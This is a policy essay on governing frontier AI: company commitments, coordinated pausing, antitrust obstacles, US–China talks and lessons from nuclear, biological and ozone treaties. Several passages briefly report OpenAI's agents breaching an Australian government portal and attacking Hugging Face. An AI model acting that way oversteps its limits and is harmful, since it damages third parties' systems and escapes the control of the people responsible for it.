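On 29 September, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The one-page document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Its four points call for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Reports describe the layers as follows:

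- **Internal controls.** The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment, and gives its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems.
- **Internal audits.** The company checks that its own controls work, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports.
- **Outside audits.** Independent evaluators assess the company.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board reviews progress reports on the controls.

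Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no enforcer. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC would have been an obvious choice to police broken promises, since it can usually act against companies that deceive their customers.

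The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. But Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions unanswered. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start.

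Independent audits and a board committee are an improvement on the vaguer promises of 2023, if companies carry them out. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack. A board committee might have learned of those warnings sooner, but the accord provides no penalty for a company that hears such a warning and continues anyway.

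### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett proposed something closer to a joint limit in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the other developers, who pause related work as well. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

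Suppose a company found that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If it stopped alone, its competitors might build the same thing a few months later. Under coordinated pausing they would stop too, so the company would lose much less by being honest about the test. The scheme could take four forms:

| Version | What makes a company pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Companies can ignore it |
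| Agreement | A contract among developers | It may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with one auditor | The same legal risk, and reliance on one set of tests |
| Legal duty | A government order | Needs legislation, and stops at the border |

Companies would also have a reason to avoid looking for dangers, since a failed test would halt their own work and annoy everyone else. Common tests and outside evaluators would make it harder to avoid looking. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. His request resembles the step in which other developers pause too, but no contract obliged anyone to follow it.

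### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition. Companies can probably share security warnings or develop common tests with little legal risk. An agreement to release better models more slowly is riskier, because it looks like a cartel restricting output.

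Safety may not justify an agreement to limit competition under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would have to argue something close to that. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, one contributor thinks the case arguably prevents officials from trading competition for safety at all. Others think the rule of reason can handle genuine safety work. Most oppose a special exemption but want the authorities to explain what they would allow. One points to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that kept competitors out.

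Companies that coordinate already face legal risk. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Publicly agreeing with a competitor's essay is not necessarily an illegal agreement, but company lawyers would understandably be nervous about further meetings.

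Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle in several ways. Congress could pass an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill at an earlier stage of negotiations. The Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. That would be quicker, but it would not stop customers from suing. Neither step would bind the European Commission, which in 2021 fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition on cleaner diesel technology. A government could also impose the limit itself. The companies would then need no agreement with each other, but they would no longer be restraining themselves.

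By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their market. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products might also agree on prices, or on rules no newcomer could meet. A narrow exemption for a published limit, with outside evaluators and an expiry date, would be harder to abuse.

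Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Altman also said OpenAI could start without an antitrust exemption. Any company is free to slow down alone, so antitrust law can explain why companies have not signed a joint limit, but not why any one of them keeps going at full speed.

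### An offer that would test them

Companies have shared warnings, adopted similar tests and begun to give outsiders access. They have not accepted a binding joint limit, and it is hard to tell whether antitrust law or their own incentives stopped them. Governments could find out by offering the narrow exemption for a year. If the companies signed a limit with real penalties, and one of them then held back a better model because of it, that would be strong evidence that they can restrain themselves. If they refused, or agreed on a limit too loose to delay anything, antitrust law would look more like an excuse.

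Amodei now wants the government to set the limits. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers an outright pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of China. As Berkowitz points out, nobody in China had similarly changed their mind. Even a perfect agreement among American companies could therefore delay frontier AI development only by about the length of their lead over China.

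## Have governments coordinated better than companies on AI?

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, but governments can negotiate with China directly. Governments have held summits on frontier AI since 2023. The United States and China have both joined some of the resulting agreements, but none of the agreements from these summits limits how powerful a system anyone may build.

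### Summits, a convention and the United Nations

| Agreement | Who joined | Binding? | Limits AI projects? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | No | More summits, and government institutes that test models |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | No | Only a plan to define severe risks | No shared thresholds at the next summit |
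| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | Signatories include the US, UK, EU, Canada and Japan, but not China | Yes, for states that ratify it | No | Ratification, country by country |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | No | No | A summit in India |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | No | No | First Dialogue in July 2026 |
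| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | No | A summit planned in Switzerland |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China and about 28 others | Sets up an organisation | No | Criticism of technology controls by one member |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | No | No | More talks in November |
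| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No | No | No deadlines for action |
| Decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons, 21 November 2026 | Members of a UN arms convention | Undecided | Weapons only | Two years of drafting |

At the Seoul summit, governments and companies made similar promises. Ministers said they would bring proposals to the next summit, in Paris, on when a model's risks become severe. Nine months later, they left Paris without agreeing on shared thresholds. Companies did somewhat better with the same deadline, since at least twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety policies by March 2025. But their task was easier, because each could write its own policy without anyone else's consent.

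The Bletchley summit had more useful results. Britain and the United States set up the institutes that now test frontier models, and governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives negotiators a common summary of the evidence.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, produced the only general treaty in the table. The treaty comes into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they and their companies use AI. But it does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems. A company could therefore train a superintelligence in a member state without breaching the treaty, as long as its tests did not threaten anyone's rights.

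The 40 experts on the UN's panel summarise the evidence on non-military AI but may not recommend policies. Governments discuss that evidence and many other topics at a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to go further and develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Guterres cannot impose one, and the United States had been rejecting global governance of AI throughout the autumn.

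China launched its own organisation in July. Roytburg counts 29 countries in it, none of them a major Western democracy, while Asia Times (2026) reports 28 partner nations, which may exclude China itself. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. In September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries that joined to get more AI would probably accept limits on it only in exchange for better access.

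France and Canada signed the Paris Call, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no common risk limits, so a company can keep these promises regardless of how risky its releases are.

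The weapons decision could lead to binding rules, but only on one use of AI. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed in Geneva to start drafting a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so either country could block the final text.

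### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrow promise that both governments put in writing.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, soon after a White House memo had accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). He and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals, but Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped move AI into more practical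 dialogue.

Reuters reported in July that the US and Chinese governments were planning AI talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. The talks began in New York on 20 September, during a trade meeting between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI talks in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, but they were only the first since Trump returned to office.

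Xi then came to Washington for a summit on 24 September. That morning, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. These positions are compatible only if current arrangements already keep AI under human control, and neither leader explained why that would be true.

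Each government published a list of results after the summit. The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, or SI | AI |
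| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

The texts match closely except in their name for AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". This makes little practical difference for now, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a rule about "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot in one language and no existing system in the other.

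The missing definition is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained how serious an incident must be to require a warning, or what each side would tell the other. About seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

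CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts still saw some value in the summit because they thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse. The Chinese and American militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which might help if one country mistook an AI accident for an attack.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

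In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Six days after the speech, the United States tightened its chip controls.

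Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports each leader's remarks separately. Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the article reports no joint promise about AI and does not mention the incident channel.

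Trump and Bessent described much more. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it both as a rule that people would take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These rules are very different. If a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, the attack meets the second rule because a person launched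 it, but breaks the first because no person took part in choosing the targets.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The leaders may well have agreed on something, but it is easier to hold either country to Biden's narrower agreement on nuclear weapons because both governments put it in writing.

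Bessent also said that American companies needed to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit may not be a good place for an AI agreement, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

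### What one government can do alone

The US government has had much more effect on AI companies at home. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials called the framework voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On the 12th of that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice. After seeing a competitor forced to withdraw its best models,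 a company has a strong reason to accept a nominally voluntary request.

A government can force an unwilling company to stop, but no group of companies has ever done this to a competitor. The Seoul commitments depended on each company stopping itself, and the companies' joint commitment of September 2026 has no penalties.

The Chinese government has similar power. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Each government could therefore stop a release at home, but the two have not agreed on when they would both do so.

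The current American system would be a poor basis for that agreement. It applies mainly to the release of finished models, whereas supporters of a ban or a slowdown want to limit training. An order that keeps customers from using a model, as happened with Anthropic's withdrawn models, does not stop a company from building the next one. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Unless officials disclose why they hold a model back, China cannot check that the reason was safety and has no standard to match.

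A 30-day review would only slightly reduce the United States' lead. Chinese models are about six to eight months behind on private tests, so delaying every American release by a month would shrink the public gap by roughly an eighth to a sixth. The reduction would not grow with each new model, because companies could keep training while officials tested the previous one. A pause in training would reduce the lead more the longer it lasted.

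### Governments and companies compared

| | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings | Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement since 2025 | The US and China agreed on a channel in September 2026, without defining an incident |
| Letting outsiders check | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators | No government inspects another country's developers |
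| Stopping someone else's model | Impossible | The US stopped two for 19 days |
| Including China | Partly: the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments | Yes, in talks and declarations |
| Joint limit on development | None | None |

On this record, governments have not coordinated better than companies. Neither group has accepted a joint limit, but companies have done more of the practical work, such as warning each other about threats and giving outsiders access. Governments have involved more of the world, and the United States and China achieved something real when they published nearly the same words about AI incidents.

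The comparison is a little unfair to governments. American companies share a legal system and a government that can punish them, while countries have to cooperate without either. Companies also had closer relationships to begin with, since many of their leaders and researchers have worked together.

Still, governments' advantage over companies has been their power at home rather than their ability to agree with each other. Each country has so far left restraint to the others, much as the public-good argument predicts. A limit becomes enforceable when governments make the decision instead of companies, but someone still has to persuade governments to adopt one.

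The European Union is a partial exception. Its 27 members share binding rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine a developer or require it to withdraw a model from the European market. The AI Act does not cap training, but it shows that countries can regulate AI together when they have a common legislature, which the United States and China lack.

### Why is there no limit?

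Rivalry is the most obvious explanation. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in their competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together".

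Rivalry between the United States and China can discourage other countries from limiting AI too. Most of the world's frontier developers are in those two countries, so a limit that excluded them would burden the signatories and protect them very little. This may help explain why the six governments that signed the Paris Call set no limits, even though they are friendly with one another.

Diplomacy is also slow. The weapons negotiators took 13 years to start drafting and have given themselves two more to finish. Two years is several times as long as the best Chinese models might need to pass today's American ones. But governments can move quickly when they want to. Officials discussed an incident channel in New York on 20 September, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports, and their leaders agreed to it within a week. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without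 a treaty. Slowness can explain why no detailed treaty exists, but not why the two governments haven't tried a simple temporary limit.

Uncertainty about the danger probably matters more. The analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, and the American and Chinese governments have each suspected that the warnings were meant to help the other. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese state media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to give the United States one, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The rhetoric has since cooled, but a government that thinks a warning is a trick will expect to gain by racing, even if it would be better off slowing down.

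A shared scientific assessment could help most here. Chinese officials have little reason to believe an American company about the danger of AI, and American officials have little reason to believe Chinese state media. Both might believe an experiment that their own scientists had repeated. The two governments' planned exchange of testing methods is therefore more useful than it sounds, even though it sets no limits on either country.

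Lobbying is a less convincing explanation for the autumn of 2026 than it would have been earlier. Amodei and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules on 23 September, and the White House refused. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Other companies may have lobbied against limits, and Roytburg points out that the industry was not united behind the two men. Companies can also support international rules in general while weakening each particular rule. Words like "where appropriate" in the Paris Call are consistent with this, though a cautious government lawyer might have chosen them too.

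Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, thinks only a crisis will bring agreement. The events of 2026 offer some support for this. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September Washington and Beijing had agreed on an incident channel. Both the crises and the agreement were fairly small. Those months also saw public appeals from AI companies and preparations for a summit, among other things, so it is hard to know how much the incidents contributed.

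A larger crisis might make agreement harder. If an American AI damaged Chinese hospitals, Chinese leaders might suspect an attack and speed up their own programme. If Chatham House is right about how governments behave, that is another reason to draft an agreement before a crisis, as MIRI has, and to test the inspections now.

### What would count as progress

A working incident channel between governments would be a good start. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems. An American official would need to warn Beijing before Chinese engineers found the intrusion and mistook it for a military attack. The company would first have to tell its own government, the official would need to know whom to call, and the person in Beijing would have to believe the warning.

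In the Australian case, the first of those stages failed. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline between governments would be little use if a company waited three months to report the problem. Each government could fix this on its own by requiring its companies to report serious incidents within hours or days. The United States and China could then publish a common definition of an incident, name the offices responsible and practise with a false alarm.

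The first real warning from one government to another would be better evidence than any of this, especially if it embarrassed the country that sent it. One honest warning would do much to settle whether a rival would ever admit a dangerous mistake, which former government advisers can dispute for years.

Progress on military AI would mean one written rule with the same scope in English and Chinese. The two governments would have to choose between Bessent's versions or agree on something in between, such as requiring a person to approve each type of target. Even the narrower version would be worth having in writing.

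None of these steps would limit frontier development. A limit set by governments should be judged the same way as one agreed among companies, by whether any developer holds back a model because of it. Even a modest limit could meet that standard. For example, the two governments might agree that no company in either country would start a training run above a certain size until its own government's institute had tested the company's previous model and shared the results with the other. If a Chinese and an American company each waited a month because of that rule, governments would have put a limit into effect, which companies have so far only discussed.

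## What nuclear, biological and environmental treaties show

The United States and China have not agreed to limit frontier AI, but rival governments have often tried to limit other dangerous technologies. Some of these attempts led to agreements that lasted for decades, and others failed before anyone signed a treaty. Five are especially relevant because an AI treaty would face many of the same problems.

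### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a weapon. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

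Bernard Baruch, the financier who led the American negotiators, added punishments that no country could veto. Presenting *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to a UN commission, he warned that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left little time for debate.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance.

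Each sequence put one side at risk. The American plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan with little loss to themselves. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

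The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and ten years later it and the United States had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The advisers also mistakenly thought the authority could treat nuclear fuel so that it would work in power stations but not in bombs,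 which Zaidi and Dafoe say is impossible. An AI treaty that let people use supposedly harmless models would depend on a similar distinction.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments tried something more modest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

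Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material that those other members declare, but this works less well for material that a country hides. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up a stronger inspection agreement, but signing it is voluntary.

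In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, although many countries never wanted nuclear weapons or relied on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, produced plutonium, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had already served the rest before suspending an earlier withdrawal in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

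Another weakness is that military strikes can disrupt the inspections a treaty depends on. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped letting inspectors into the damaged facilities. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any response. In November, Xinhua reported that Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, had called for the authorities to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's AI treaty would also allow military strikes as a last resort, and these could end its inspections.

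The unequal bargain also causes trouble. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) explains that Iran was the main cause, but negotiators had also weakened the draft's language on disarmament. An AI treaty controlled by the United States and China would begin with a similar inequality, but it could still last, as the nuclear bargain has for more than fifty years.

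### START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is strong evidence that rivals can accept each other's inspectors at military bases. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, carrying up to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

Satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The treaty therefore assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could choose a missile and check that it carried no more than that. The host country could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries also exchanged data from missile tests. Both had met the treaty's limits by the end of 2001.

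New START replaced the treaty in 2010 and set lower limits, and the two governments extended it for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even careful counting, which can show whether a rival is complying, cannot keep a government in a treaty it no longer wants.

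### Why inspections are hard to accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms treaties are rare partly because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check. They may learn where a country is weak, which would help its rival win a war. Governments usually blame the shortage of treaties on the risk that the other side would cheat, but the paper considers this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. A deal therefore needs enough openness to prove compliance, but not so much that the rival would rather attack than keep its word.

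Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the total value of the deal, *G* is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the most that the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

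Suppose *λ* is 10%, *S* is 20, *G* is 150 and *k* is 1, all invented numbers. The right side is then 14, so *τ* must be at least two thirds. If satellites alone would detect 40% of attempts, the deal needs inspectors. If inspections good enough to detect two thirds of attempts would also reveal how to destroy the host's forces, the host will refuse them and there will be no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They did not limit aircraft, because a factory making passenger planes could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

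In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Better inspection methods can help governments reach agreements. In the 1980s American negotiators first wanted the right to inspect any Soviet missile site, then realised they could not accept the same inspections at home. They settled for a narrower system, which included a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. This system and a new Soviet willingness to accept inspections made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles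 possible.

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains the record differently, arguing that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) says that rivals with opposing aims cannot make meaningful agreements at all, which is hard to reconcile with START. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If so, detection would deter cheating less than Coe and Vaynman's model implies.

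Coe and Vaynman's three settings are important because they account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that share does not show that fear of inspection caused the spending.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs as weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

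The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to develop civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

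Members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. This is a severe version of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Inspectors would therefore need to examine a great many buildings closely.

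The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. It did not need inspectors to make it comply. Other members of the treaty had no good way to discover that Soviet leaders had concluded biological weapons were worth having.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government tightened enforcement.

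Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when joining and complying are in each country's interest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this test to a pause in AI. Suppose each of 100 countries can pay 10 to cut its pollution, and each cut is worth 4 to every country. If all of them cut, each gains a net 390. But a country that refuses saves 10 and loses only 4.

A small treaty can survive if its members cut only when doing so benefits them as a group. Suppose each cut costs the country making it 10 and gives every country a benefit of 4. Two members would each gain 8 at a cost of 10, so they would not cut. Three would each gain 12, a net gain of 2, and none would leave, because the other two would then stop cutting. The treaty stops growing at three members because a fourth country would get 12 by staying out and only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining.

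Now suppose the members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1 without affecting the member's. Apart from this penalty, joining lowers a country's payoff by 6, so it is worthwhile once more than 60 others have joined. Below that number membership shrinks back, and above it every country wants to join.

The Montreal Protocol had similar terms. Members banned trade in CFCs with non-members, and the treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. China and India joined after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay the extra costs of poorer ones.

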